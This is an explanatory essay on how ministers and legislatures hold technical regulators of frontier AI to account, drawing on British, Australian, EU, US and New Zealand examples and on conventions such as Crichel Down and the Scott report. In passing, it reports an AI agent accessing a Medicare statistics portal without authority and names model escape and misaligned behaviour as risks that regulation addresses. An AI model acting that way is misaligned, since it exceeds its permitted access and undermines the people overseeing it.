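# Accountability of ministers and legislatures for technical regulators of frontier AI

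## Frontier AI rules and the bodies that administer them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have started to write rules for such companies, and they usually plan to have a technical regulator administer the rules. A technical regulator is a public body that applies rules by expert judgement, for example by testing models or reviewing safety plans. Ministers then stop taking many of the decisions themselves, but Parliament still expects somebody to explain those decisions and to put things right when they go badly. It is not obvious who that is or how much they should have to answer for.

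Holding ministers and legislatures accountable for technical regulators is an old problem in medicines, nuclear power and banking. Most frontier AI regulators are still proposals or have few powers, so much of the evidence has to come from these older fields.

### What the rules ask of developers

Four duties recur in frontier AI rules: risk management, security, independent evaluation, and incident reporting. Risk management requires a developer to identify how its model could cause serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its operators' control, and to decide in advance what it will do if tests reveal such an ability. Security requires the developer to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy and enough computers can run) and to keep its own AI agents inside the environments where it trains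 and tests them. Independent evaluation means people outside the developer test the model. Incident reporting means the developer tells the government promptly when something goes wrong.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already imposes versions of these duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure computing work.

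The wording of such duties leaves much undecided. The open questions in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Australian plans, include what counts as a "serious risk", what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, and how much access outside evaluators may have to a model that its owner regards as a trade secret. An act can answer some of these questions with a number. But parliament cannot vote on every new model, so someone else has to judge whether tests have revealed everything the model can do and whether its safeguards will hold against a determined attacker.

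Specialists administer frontier AI rules because they can understand the test results, work when parliament is not sitting, and change a technical standard without waiting for a new act. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, interprets Australian policy as a signal that the government will not try to legislate for every eventuality and wants a framework that can keep pace with change. Some legislators also want to prevent ministers from making decisions about particular companies.

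Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, argued in a speech about the country's AI Safety Institute that governments must respond to frontier risks they "cannot yet fully evidence", because the chance to act may have gone by the time there is proof. If he is right, a regulator will sometimes restrain a company based on a forecast. Parliament will then have trouble judging the decision by later events, because the absence of harm could mean either that the restraint worked or that it was unnecessary.

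Setting up an agency does not guarantee that it has the experts. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that the society's chief executive asked the government in November 2026 where the testers were in the plan and how anyone would know they were capable of the work.

### The chain of delegation

In a parliamentary system, power over frontier AI passes down a chain of delegation. Voters elect a legislature, which keeps a government in office and passes an act that places duties on developers. The act gives a minister powers, often including the power to make delegated legislation (binding rules that a minister or agency makes under an act). An agency applies the rules to companies. The regulated company usually writes the risk assessment and runs the first tests, so it exercises a good deal of judgement itself.

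Accountability runs in the opposite direction to delegation. The company reports to the agency, the agency to the minister and often to parliamentary committees, the minister to the legislature, and legislators answer to the voters. At each link, the people who delegate know less than the people who act for them. In frontier AI, this gap is widest between the company and the agency. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June, so ministers could not have explained the incident before then.

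A legislature can give powers directly to an agency rather than through the minister. The minister did not delegate these powers and so cannot withdraw them, but still chooses the board members, has a large say over the agency's budget, and can give whatever instructions the act permits.

Chains of accountability take a different form in the United States and the European Union. American voters elect the President and Congress separately, no cabinet member sits in Congress, and agency heads answer to both the President and Congress. In the EU, national governments propose the members of the European Commission, the Union's executive, and the European Parliament approves and can dismiss them as a group.

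### The forms of public body

How far a minister can tell a regulator what to do depends first on the regulator's legal form. Formal instructions come in different strengths. A general direction tells a regulator how to exercise its functions overall, while a specific direction concerns one case or one company. Weaker than any direction is a duty to have regard, which obliges the regulator to consider something seriously without having to follow it. The British forms are these:

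| Form | Position in law | Who can instruct it | British example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department | Part of the department, with no separate legal existence | The minister, through the department's senior officials, on anything the law lets the minister do | AI Security Institute |
| Executive agency | Part of the department, with its own chief executive and a published framework document | The minister, who sets aims and targets and normally leaves operations to the chief executive | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
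| Statutory arm's-length body | A separate body that an act creates, usually under a board | Its board; the minister only by the means that the act provides | Health and Safety Executive |
| Non-ministerial department | A government department with a board or an official at its head and no minister | Its board or head; ministers elsewhere only by the means that statute provides | Food Standards Agency |

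Every form except the unit inside a department counts as an arm's-length body, a public body that carries out government functions with some freedom from ministers. The minister who answers for such a body in the legislature is called its sponsoring minister. Even a non-ministerial department needs someone to do this, because its head cannot take questions or move a bill in the House of Commons.

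The labels are only a rough guide to how independent a body is. An executive agency's freedom rests on a document that ministers can rewrite, so they can withdraw it when it no longer suits them. A statutory body has firmer protection, but a minister with no power to direct it may still influence a chair who hopes for reappointment or needs money for more testing staff. Australia and New Zealand use other names for their public bodies, but there too it matters whether the body is legally separate from the minister and what instructions its act allows.

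### The bodies that exist at the end of 2026

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a unit inside government with no statutory powers. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) explained in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, that it tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. By the time of that answer, it had tested over 30 models since its start in November 2023. A developer that declined to take part would break no law.

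Westminster Brief records a Commons exchange in May 2026 in which Narayan described the Institute as a way of building "deep capability in Government", alongside regulation at the point where people use AI, and a member pressed him on whether voluntary commitments were enough. The government has since added money and attention more readily than powers. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the October 2026 budget was to give the Institute another £120 million. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, that he would set up and chair an AI Cabinet Committee. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's official account of his appearance, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation.

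Legislation may also come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers undertook to consider, through the Bill and the wider regime around it, how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. Downing Street says the Bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports would give the government a good deal of information about the victims of an AI incident. It is unclear whether the Bill will also cover the developer of the model, and ministers have left the detail for discussion with parliamentarians and technical experts.

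It has also become harder to tell which minister answers for the Institute. When Narayan gave his written answer in October 2025, he was at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed the Institute. A year later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke as Minister for Artificial Intelligence under the names of the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office issued its own announcement that day jointly with the Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) set out its concerns about the technology in a letter sent directly to the Prime Minister. Because the Institute has no statute, a prime minister can move it between departments without an act of Parliament.

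Unlike the British Institute, the EU AI Office is backed by binding law. It is part of the European Commission, within the directorate-general for digital policy, and the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine the providers of these models. The Office has little formal distance from its political leadership, because the Commission itself decides whether to impose a fine.

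In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the department renamed the center, previously the US AI Safety Institute, and assigned it to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers. As a unit of an executive department, it takes instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and ultimately from the President.

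Australia has two AI bodies and plans a third. Its AI Safety Institute sits in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Keep Australians safe* assigns the institute to monitor and test AI, share its findings, and advise ministers and existing regulators, who still enforce the law in their own sectors. *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 ministerial release by Charlton, Albanese and Ayres, then announced an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to speed up a set of national AI standards, which the ministers expected to legislate early in 2027. According to The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese vows to protect Australian creatives from having work ripped off*, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, put the Office in his own department because AI affects every portfolio.

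### The Australian proposal of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Albanese and three of his ministers announced that the standards would include mandatory safety and security rules for every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia. They proposed "a new targeted regulator for AI safety", in the words of the joint statement that iTnews quoted. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls through all stages of development and deployment;
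- identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, covering governance, risk management and transparency;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The last of these deserves more attention because a company would have to obey rules that do not yet exist, and whoever writes them will hold much of the power in the scheme.

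The regulator would enforce the obligations with "significant penalties". It would work with the AI Safety Institute, which is to provide technical expertise and oversight as global standards evolve. According to Information Age, officials said the Institute would carry out the safety assessments itself. Albanese said the regulator would be part of bills the government was already writing (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Ministers expected to give further details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to bring them to parliament in 2027.

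Albanese called Australia a "first mover", according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. The claim is somewhat overstated, because the EU's duties are already law. A dedicated regulator for frontier AI, separate from the bodies that oversee the rest of the economy, would be newer.

On the same day, the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. These include considering mandatory reporting, by a deadline, of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. The reviewers suggested criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches. They also raised the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm its model caused. In accepting the recommendations,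 the government committed only to examining these options.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote to the Prime Minister on 12 October, before the plan appeared, and Piper Alderman traced each of the plan's six obligations to a recommendation in that letter. The committee's final report followed, with 46 recommendations that do not bind the government. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes several of them, including a standing parliamentary committee on AI, more money for the Institute, and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also recommended that regulators be barred from basing a penalty on information that a company had to disclose about possible unauthorised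 activity, though they could still investigate for themselves.

There is no draft bill and no start date. Ministers have described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, but have not set a legal test based on computing power, capability, revenue or some other measure. They have not decided how large the penalties will be, whether directors will be personally liable, what an independent evaluation must involve or which incidents a company must report. They have made no commitment to limit the use of what companies disclose.

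They have said even less about the regulator itself. They have not announced its legal form, whether a board or a single commissioner will run it, who will appoint and remove its head, how it will be funded, or whether a minister may give it directions. The Associated Press compared the plan to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an office that dates from 2015 and enforces the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The drafters could copy that model, but no minister has committed to it.

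The government has not named a sponsoring minister either. Albanese made the announcement jointly with his deputy, Richard Marles, and the home affairs and industry ministers, any of whom could plausibly get the job. The Institute complicates the choice because, if it stays where it is, the industry minister will be able to instruct the people who test the models, however independent of ministers the bill makes the regulator that acts on their results.

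## What ministerial responsibility means

Ministerial responsibility is a convention that no court enforces. Its content comes from what ministers have said and done in past cases and from what their legislatures have tolerated. People use the phrase both for the demand that a minister explain what happened and for the separate demand that the minister take the blame for it. These demands are easier to keep apart with a stricter definition of accountability than the everyday one.

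### A definition of accountability

In 2007, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

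Suppose the AI Security Institute's staff test a model and find nothing alarming, but the model then helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The minister tells the House of Commons what the testers did, and members question whether the testing was good enough. The House then forms a view, which can range from accepting the minister's account to calling for the minister to resign.

For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely supplying information because consequences are possible, even if none follow. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress, and because a forum sometimes approves of what it hears. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras counts as a consequence. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, auditors expose waste, parliament then presses the minister, and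 the minister presses the head of the agency.

The political scientist Lindberg counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature. He objects to defining it as a social relation between an actor and a forum because he thinks this does not clearly distinguish accountability from other limits on an actor's freedom. His objection has some merit, so it matters what the definition leaves out.

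Accountability requires more than transparency. A frontier AI company that publishes its safety framework, as the Australian plan would require, informs the public, but it becomes accountable only when a regulator or committee can question it about the framework and act on the answers.

Control differs from accountability because it includes steering people in advance, through orders, budgets and laws. A minister who instructs a regulator is controlling it, even if the regulator never has to account to the minister. A parliamentary committee can hold the same regulator to account without having the power to direct it. A legislature can therefore give up control of individual decisions and still hold the regulator to account for them.

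Courts decide legal liability by judging conduct against detailed standards, whereas members of parliament largely decide for themselves what they will tolerate. A minister might therefore act lawfully throughout and still lose the confidence of the House. The Solicitors Journal's *Attorney General provides lawyers with new guidance* describes advice to British government lawyers that a decision is unlawful only if no tenable legal argument supports it. A minister may properly go ahead despite a high risk of losing in court, provided the lawyers have explained the risk. So a minister might lose a case about restrictions on an AI developer and have little to apologise for in the Commons.

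Blame is a finding of fault, which is only one of the judgements a forum may reach. Answerability is the duty to inform, explain and take questions, whether or not one is at fault, and it covers the part of the process before judgement. A minister who is only answerable faces no consequences for a bad answer.

It can be hard to decide whom to hold accountable for a decision in a large organisation, because many people contribute to it and outsiders can seldom tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member, or each member only for their own part. In the Westminster system, Parliament holds the person at the top to account. It therefore always knows whom to summon, but it may punish someone who did little or nothing wrong.

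### Crichel Down

In 1952 the Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, told the Commons that every departmental minister was responsible to Parliament for "the policy and administration of his Department" (Hansard, 1952). He made no exception for things the minister knew nothing about. Two years later, a dispute over 725 acres of Dorset farmland tested the rule.

The Air Ministry bought land at Crichel Down before the Second World War for a bombing range. In 1950 it no longer needed the site, and the Ministry of Agriculture took it over and placed it under the Agricultural Land Commission, an independent statutory body. The Commission concluded that the land would produce more food as a single farm than if it were added to neighbouring farms. In 1952 Commander Marten, whose wife had succeeded one of the former owners, asked to buy land back. The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, consulted the Commission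 again, received the same advice and refused. His ministry sold the land to the Commissioners of Crown Lands. They already had a tenant in mind when they learned that officials had promised to consider other applicants.

A public inquiry under Sir Andrew Clark found no bribery or personal dishonesty, but it criticised several officials. A columnist in The Spectator's *At Westminster* thought the report excused Dugdale from responsibility for the muddles but showed that he had not been very acute. Dugdale nevertheless resigned on 20 July 1954, telling the Commons that he accepted full responsibility for any mistakes and inefficiency of officials in his department, just as he took the credit for their successes (Hansard 1954).

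Crichel Down is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, though it became the textbook example of a minister resigning for what his officials had done. Dugdale had personally decided to keep the land as one farm, and he defended that decision to the House. He was also under pressure from his own backbenchers, and an opposition speaker remarked that they were happy to have a minister's scalp.

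The affair is also relevant to technical regulators because the Commission had sent Dugdale its conclusion without the evidence behind it. He defended this practice, arguing that an independent body is useful because it can sift the evidence and reach a considered opinion. He was therefore answering to Parliament for a decision based on expert advice that he could not check from the papers he had. A minister who receives a one-page assessment of an AI model without the test results is in much the same position. The three-man committee that reviewed the officials' futures thought that the organisational relationship between the ministry's headquarters, the Commission and the Agricultural Land Service might be as much to blame as any individual.

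### Maxwell Fyfe's four categories

The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, closed the debate. Critics had complained that if ministers must defend whatever their officials do, the officials answer to nobody. He replied that civil servants answer wholly to their minister, who can dismiss them, and that the minister's duty to Parliament depends on what the official did. He set out four categories, which are recorded in Hansard. They apply most directly to people who work inside a department, such as the staff of the AI Security Institute, so the examples here are imagined cases at the Institute.

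A minister must protect an official who has carried out the minister's explicit order. If a minister told the Institute to stop testing one company's models, the decision would be the minister's own. Parliament could expect the facts, the reasons and a remedy, and could demand a resignation if the reasons were bad enough. Members would first have to establish who gave the order, because Narayan holds a joint post in two departments (UK Government, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026), and a more senior minister heads each.

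An official may also have acted properly under a policy set by the minister. Maxwell Fyfe's rule was that the minister must protect and defend such an official too. If ministers approve a testing programme that concentrates on biological and cyber risks, the Institute follows it, and a model causes a different kind of harm, the minister has to explain the choice of priorities and change them if they were wrong. Blaming the testers would be improper because they followed the policy.

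The next category covers mistakes and delays that involve no important policy issue and no serious claim to individual rights. The minister acknowledges the mistake, accepts responsibility despite not having been personally involved, and promises to correct the problem within the department. The official stays anonymous. A wrong figure in a published test report would be an example. The minister would owe the House information and a correction, but would not be expected to resign.

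Finally, an official may do something reprehensible that the minister did not know about and disapproves of, such as selling a developer's confidential test results. The minister need not defend the official and may discipline or dismiss him. But the minister must still tell Parliament what went wrong and give "an account of his stewardship", which in practice means explaining how it could have happened and what will stop it from happening again.

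Maxwell Fyfe did not say that a minister had a duty to resign in any of these cases, although he spoke on the day a colleague resigned. His scheme covers small honest mistakes and disgraceful conduct, but not an honest mistake on a matter of great importance. That may well be the most likely serious failure for a frontier AI body, where competent people could test a model in good faith and miss a dangerous ability. The natural extension of his scheme is for the minister to acknowledge and correct the mistake, as with a small one. It is less clear that the House would, or should, let the officials stay anonymous when the stakes were so high.

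He dealt more fully with the argument that government had grown too large for any minister to follow. A minister, he said, can issue standing instructions and make rules to ensure that matters of importance, difficulty or political danger come to his attention. A minister therefore has less room to plead ignorance. One who has never decided which test results must reach the private office is at fault for that omission, even if he knew nothing about the result that mattered.

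### The Scott report, the 1997 resolutions and the Ministerial Code

Forty years after Crichel Down, the argument had moved from who should resign to whether ministers had told Parliament the truth. The trial of three executives of Matrix Churchill, an English machine-tool maker, collapsed in November 1992. Prosecutors had accused them of deceiving the government to export equipment to Iraq, but it emerged in court that the government had known a good deal about what the company was selling. Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, investigated and reported in February 1996. He found that ministers had relaxed their guidelines on such exports after the Iran–Iraq war but kept telling members of parliament that the policy was unchanged.

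Scott accepted that William Waldegrave, the junior minister who had signed many of the misleading letters, had not meant to deceive anyone. No minister resigned, and the government survived the Commons debate by one vote. Scott's lasting contribution was to argue that ministers who escape blame because they were not personally involved must in return be forthcoming about what happened. He made the duty to inform Parliament central to the convention, because Parliament cannot judge events it does not know about.

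The House of Commons put much of this into a resolution on 19 March 1997, and the House of Lords did the same the next day. The October 2025 edition of the UK Government's *Ministerial Code* includes the terms of the Commons resolution. Under these terms, ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments and agencies decide and do. They must give Parliament accurate and truthful information and correct any inadvertent error at the earliest opportunity. They may refuse information only when disclosure would be against the public interest. A minister who deliberately misleads Parliament should offer to resign to the Prime Minister.

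Ministers therefore face a stated expectation of resignation only for deliberate deceit, not for failures of policy or administration, however serious. This matters a great deal for technical subjects, because a minister who repeats an expert finding in good faith has not knowingly misled anyone if the finding turns out to be false. Accountability in such cases depends mostly on the duty to correct the record. If a minister assured the Commons that a model's safeguards had held in testing, and the testers had misread their results, the minister would have to return and say so. The wording of this duty fits less well when the statement was true at the time but an update to the model made it false a month later.

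The Prime Minister, not Parliament, enforces the Ministerial Code and is the ultimate judge of a breach. The UK Government describes the Code as the Prime Minister's document. An Independent Adviser may start an investigation after notifying the Prime Minister, who decides on the penalty, such as a public apology or temporary loss of salary. Andy Burnham has said he will chair the Cabinet committee on AI, so the person who judges ministers' conduct on AI would also lead the policy.

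Ministers also do not accept that Parliament should write the Code. In a reply of June 2026, reproduced in Beyond the Vote (2026), the government said that the Code's contents are a matter for the Prime Minister. It was responding to a Commons committee's complaint that ministers kept announcing important policies to the media first. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Government must comply with Ministerial Code or rewrite it*, the chair, Simon Hoare, described a cycle in which the Speaker reprimands a minister, the minister apologises or offers a justification, and the same breach happens again a few weeks later. Solicitor News reported that the government then agreed to revise the Code. The government cannot revise the 1997 resolutions itself, because they belong to the two Houses.

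### Being accountable without being at fault

Sir Robin Butler, the head of the civil service, told the Scott inquiry that ministers are always accountable, meaning they must give Parliament an account, but are responsible, meaning at fault, only for things in which they had some personal part. Governments have relied on this distinction ever since.

There is a good case for this. Nobody can read every evaluation of every model, and legislatures set up technical regulators partly so that ministers do not have to. It would be odd to punish a minister for failing to second-guess a specialist. Bovens makes the general moral argument that judging individuals by what they actually contributed is far more adequate than judging them by their formal position. In practice, if ministers could lose their jobs over any official's error, they would have a strong reason to conceal errors. Ministers rarely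 resign over their officials' mistakes anyway, so insisting that they should would mostly produce insincere apologies.

Critics object that the distinction can leave nobody at fault. The minister gives a full account but says the decision was operational, and the official who made it speaks only for the minister. Parliament then has an explanation but no one to judge, which is answerability rather than accountability in Bovens's sense. In 1996 the Commons Public Service Committee concluded that it was impossible to draw an absolute line between matters for which a minister is personally to blame and matters for which he merely accounts.

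Money is a large part of the difficulty. Lord Turnbull, a former head of the civil service, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that even when a failure is plainly operational, the underlying reason is often a lack of resources, which is a matter of policy (*The accountability of civil servants*, 2012). If an AI regulator misses a dangerous model because it has four testers for the work of forty, the minister had no part in the test but may well have set the budget.

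Officials can also suffer when a minister denies involvement in a failure, because the minister's defence depends on publicly blaming someone who has much less opportunity to reply. In November 2011 the Home Secretary told the Commons that border checks on some travellers had been relaxed without her knowledge, and Brodie Clark, the head of the UK Border Force, was suspended. The Constitution Committee notes that he later resigned, claiming that her comments amounted to constructive dismissal. In 1995 an earlier home secretary dismissed the head of the prison service after a similar dispute.

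The distinction is therefore reasonable as a rule about fault, but ministers should have to justify relying on it. A minister who claims not to have been involved in a decision should tell Parliament who took it, with what instructions and resources, and what warnings had reached the minister. If the instructions were poor or the resources plainly inadequate, the minister is still at fault. Otherwise, Parliament needs to be able to question the person who took the decision.

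### Agencies, accounting officers and the Osmotherly Rules

The reform that did most to put such a person in front of Parliament began in 1988, when Margaret Thatcher's efficiency advisers proposed in a report, *The Next Steps*, that departments hand over much of their executive work to agencies. Ministers would set policy objectives and budgets. The head of each agency would have as much freedom as possible in meeting those objectives and would take personal responsibility for the results. The advisers thought ministers could not realistically know about every operational question in depth.

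After the reform, chief executives began to reply to members' written questions on operational matters, and select committees could examine them on targets that ministers had published. The convention itself changed less, because the minister still had to answer for the agency as a whole. The Constitution Committee concluded in 2012 that the accountability arrangements of arm's-length bodies supplement ministers' responsibility to Parliament and do not replace it. Penny Ciniewicz, who ran the Valuation Office Agency, told the committee that she performed her duties in support of the minister's accountability.

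The convention is weakest for non-ministerial departments, over which another department keeps only a "watching brief". The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says in its explainer *Public bodies* that official accountability for them is unclear, and it has advised the government to avoid creating more. This is a reason not to make a British AI regulator a non-ministerial department, even though doing so would give it distance from ministers.

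Officials have long answered personally to Parliament for how public bodies spend their money. The official who does this for a particular body is called its accounting officer. In an arm's-length body this is usually the chief executive, who appears before the Commons Public Accounts Committee. The permanent secretary, the most senior official in the sponsoring department, answers for all of the department's money, including what it passes on to its public bodies.

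According to the Institute for Government, an accounting officer who considers a minister's request improper, irregular, infeasible or poor value for money can also ask for a ministerial direction, which is a formal instruction to proceed despite the officer's objection. The government must publish the direction promptly unless there is a need for confidentiality. It concerns the use of public resources, and differs from the general and specific directions that a regulator's act may provide for. It records that the choice was the minister's. If a minister insisted on an AI testing centre that the accounting officer thought nobody could staff, a published direction would make it hard for the minister to deny involvement later.

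An accounting officer answers for feasibility and value for money, not for whether a particular model was safe to release, although these questions are fairly close. The Public Accounts Committee could ask, and the National Audit Office could examine, whether the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute had paid for staff able to do the work. Because the Institute is a unit inside government, the accounting officer who replied would normally be a permanent secretary, not the Institute's head.

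On most other subjects, civil servants who appear before select committees follow the Osmotherly Rules, government guidance named after the official who drafted the 1980 version. They give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction, a principle the Ministerial Code repeats. The minister decides who attends, although under the 2014 edition ministers should normally agree when a committee asks for a named official. Witnesses may set out facts and explain government policy, but they do not disclose the advice they gave to ministers or offer personal opinions on whether the policy is right. The government wrote the rules for its own staff, and Parliament has never accepted that they limit its power to summon witnesses.

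This restriction is serious for a technical subject. A tester from the AI Security Institute could tell a committee how an evaluation worked and what it found. If members asked whether ministers had ignored a warning, or whether voluntary testing was adequate, the tester would have to leave the answer to a minister who probably understood the evidence less well. The staff of a separate statutory body are usually not civil servants, so the rules do not bind them in the same way. Its chair and chief executive can give a committee their own judgement. Parliament therefore has its own reason to want a regulator to be legally separate, because it can then question witnesses who are able to disagree with the minister.

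## What ministers answer for when an agency takes the decisions

When a separate regulator makes a decision about an AI model, its chief executive can explain the decision to a committee, but the minister has still settled much of what lies behind it. *Working with public bodies*, the Institute for Government's guide for new ministers, warns them that "the buck stops with you" and also advises them not to manage a body's daily operations. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but a member of parliament drafting a question needs a more exact principle. The most workable one is that ministers answer for the powers they hold, including those they don't use.

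### Accountability follows power

Suppose a regulator clears a frontier model for release, and a criminal gang then uses the model to help shut down a hospital's computers. If the law gave the minister no say over individual models, it makes little sense to ask the minister why this one was cleared. But the minister can explain why they chose the regulator's chair, why they proposed the budget they did, and why they did or did not tell the regulator that cyberattacks mattered more than other risks.

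Ministers should answer for the powers they leave unused as well as those they use, because otherwise they could escape criticism by doing nothing. AI models change within months, so leaving an old instruction in place may matter as much as issuing a new one. Ministers cannot explain every power they leave unused each day, but it is fair to expect an explanation if someone had warned them of a problem or a competent minister would have asked about it.

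Ministers often reply that nobody told them. The strength of this excuse depends on their power to obtain information. Under New Zealand's *Crown Entities Act 2004*, which sets common rules for public bodies outside the government departments, a board must give its minister any information about operations and performance that the minister requests. It can refuse only to protect someone's privacy or its own independent judgement in a particular matter. The minister can also review the body's performance at any time, after consulting it. A New Zealand minister who did not know that an AI regulator had a year's backlog of tests would therefore have to explain why nobody had asked. In Britain, according to the Institute for Government, civil servants in sponsor teams monitor a public body and keep the minister informed about it. If a warning reaches the sponsor team but not the minister, the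 failure lies in the minister's own department.

Critics could object that the principle rewards ministers for giving powers away, because they have less to explain when they keep fewer powers. A government that expected trouble from AI could pass an act leaving every decision to an independent agency, and then refer all awkward questions to the agency.

Ministers remain answerable for giving up a power, because doing so is itself a use of power. The minister who proposes it has to justify it and explain who will hold the power and who can question the holder. In New Zealand, the government can by order move a body from the category that ministers control most closely to a more independent one. The minister must present the order to the House of Representatives, which can disallow it, so members have a chance to ask for the reasons. Ministers also cannot give up their ability to propose new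 legislation, so a minister who inherits an independent regulator that repeatedly fails must at some point defend the arrangement or try to change it.

This answer only partly works. On any subject, members can ask why a minister has not changed the law, and the minister can easily reply that the matter is under review. The minister who designed the scheme may also have left office long before it fails. Detailed answers about a decision must come from whoever now has the power to make it. A legislature should therefore take a power from a minister only if it gives that power to someone its committees can question. Delegation then changes who must explain a decision without reducing how much they must explain.

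The principle also puts pressure on ministers to intervene. A minister who can overrule a regulator in individual cases has to explain every refusal to do so. Developers that lose a decision will demand intervention, as will groups that think a model is unsafe, and the minister may well give way. Legislatures that do not want ministers deciding such cases should not give them the power to overrule.

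### Ministerial powers in order of intrusiveness

Two statutes already contain versions of most of these powers. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees how social media and search companies deal with illegal and harmful content. The New Zealand act sorts statutory bodies into three types according to how far ministers can direct them on policy. Neither act concerns frontier AI, but Ofcom's work is partly comparable because it involves writing technical codes for large companies, many of them based abroad, whose products change quickly.

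The powers run from those that shape a regulator's general circumstances to those that can reach a single company:

| Power | Legal form | What a legislature can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the law | A bill, or a decision not to bring one | Which serious risks does no regulator have the power to deal with, and why? |
| Appointing and removing leaders | A written notice from the minister or the head of state | What does the new head know about AI, and why did the last one go? |
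| Setting budget and pay | Spending plans, fees or levies, and pay rules | Can the regulator afford the testers it needs? |
| Stating priorities | A public statement to which the regulator must have regard | Which risks did the minister put first, and which did that push down the list? |
| General directions | A written instruction on policy | Why was persuasion not enough, and what did the regulator say in reply? |
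| Approving or rejecting codes | A power to block a draft or order changes | What did the minister change, and on what evidence? |
| Specific directions | An instruction about one case or company | Why this company, and who asked for the instruction? |
| Emergency powers | An instruction in response to a stated threat | What was the threat, and when does the instruction end? |

Ministers control most of the time a parliament spends on new bills, so they answer for what the law leaves out as well as what it contains. Some acts set a time for asking about the gaps. Part 9 of the Online Safety Act, *Secretary of State's functions in relation to regulated services* (2024), requires the minister to review how well the whole scheme works, including whether Ofcom has effective powers to gather information and enforce the rules, and to lay the results before Parliament. The review must take place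 between two and five years after the last of the main duties on companies comes into force. That would be too slow for frontier AI, because a gap as large as the one for AI agents could open and cause harm between two reviews.

Appointments come next, and here New Zealand's three types of statutory body differ a good deal:

| | Crown agent | Autonomous Crown entity | Independent Crown entity |
|---|---|---|---|
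| Who appoints board members | Minister | Minister | Governor-General, on the minister's recommendation |
| Longest single term | Three years | Three years | Five years |
| Grounds for removal | The minister's discretion | Any reason the minister thinks sufficient | Just cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty |
| Who normally sets members' pay | Minister | Minister | Remuneration Authority |
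| Effect of a policy direction | The body must give effect to it | The body must have regard to it | None, unless another act permits the direction |

For all three types, the minister may choose only people who, in the minister's opinion, have the appropriate knowledge, skills and experience. Members of the House can apply this standard by asking which board member understands how to test a model. They will find removals harder to examine. A minister who removes a member of an autonomous Crown entity must state the reasons in the notice, but for a Crown agent the notice need only give the date. The power to dismiss without reasons is stronger in practice than its place near the top of the first table suggests, because a board member who can lose the job at any time may act on a hint from the minister, which leaves no document for the House to ask about.

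Ministers can influence an agency less visibly through its funding. The New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Guide for Ministers Statutory Crown Entities performance levers* lists adjusting a body's funding, subject to Cabinet, among a minister's options. Pay deserves separate questions because a regulator with enough money overall may still lose its best candidates to AI companies. A New Zealand board agrees terms with its chief executive but needs the written consent of the Public Service Commissioner, who must consider government expectations and the prudent use of public money, and must give reasons for refusing. If an AI regulator failed to hire its preferred chief executive because the Commissioner refused consent, the House would need to hear from the Commissioner as well as the minister.

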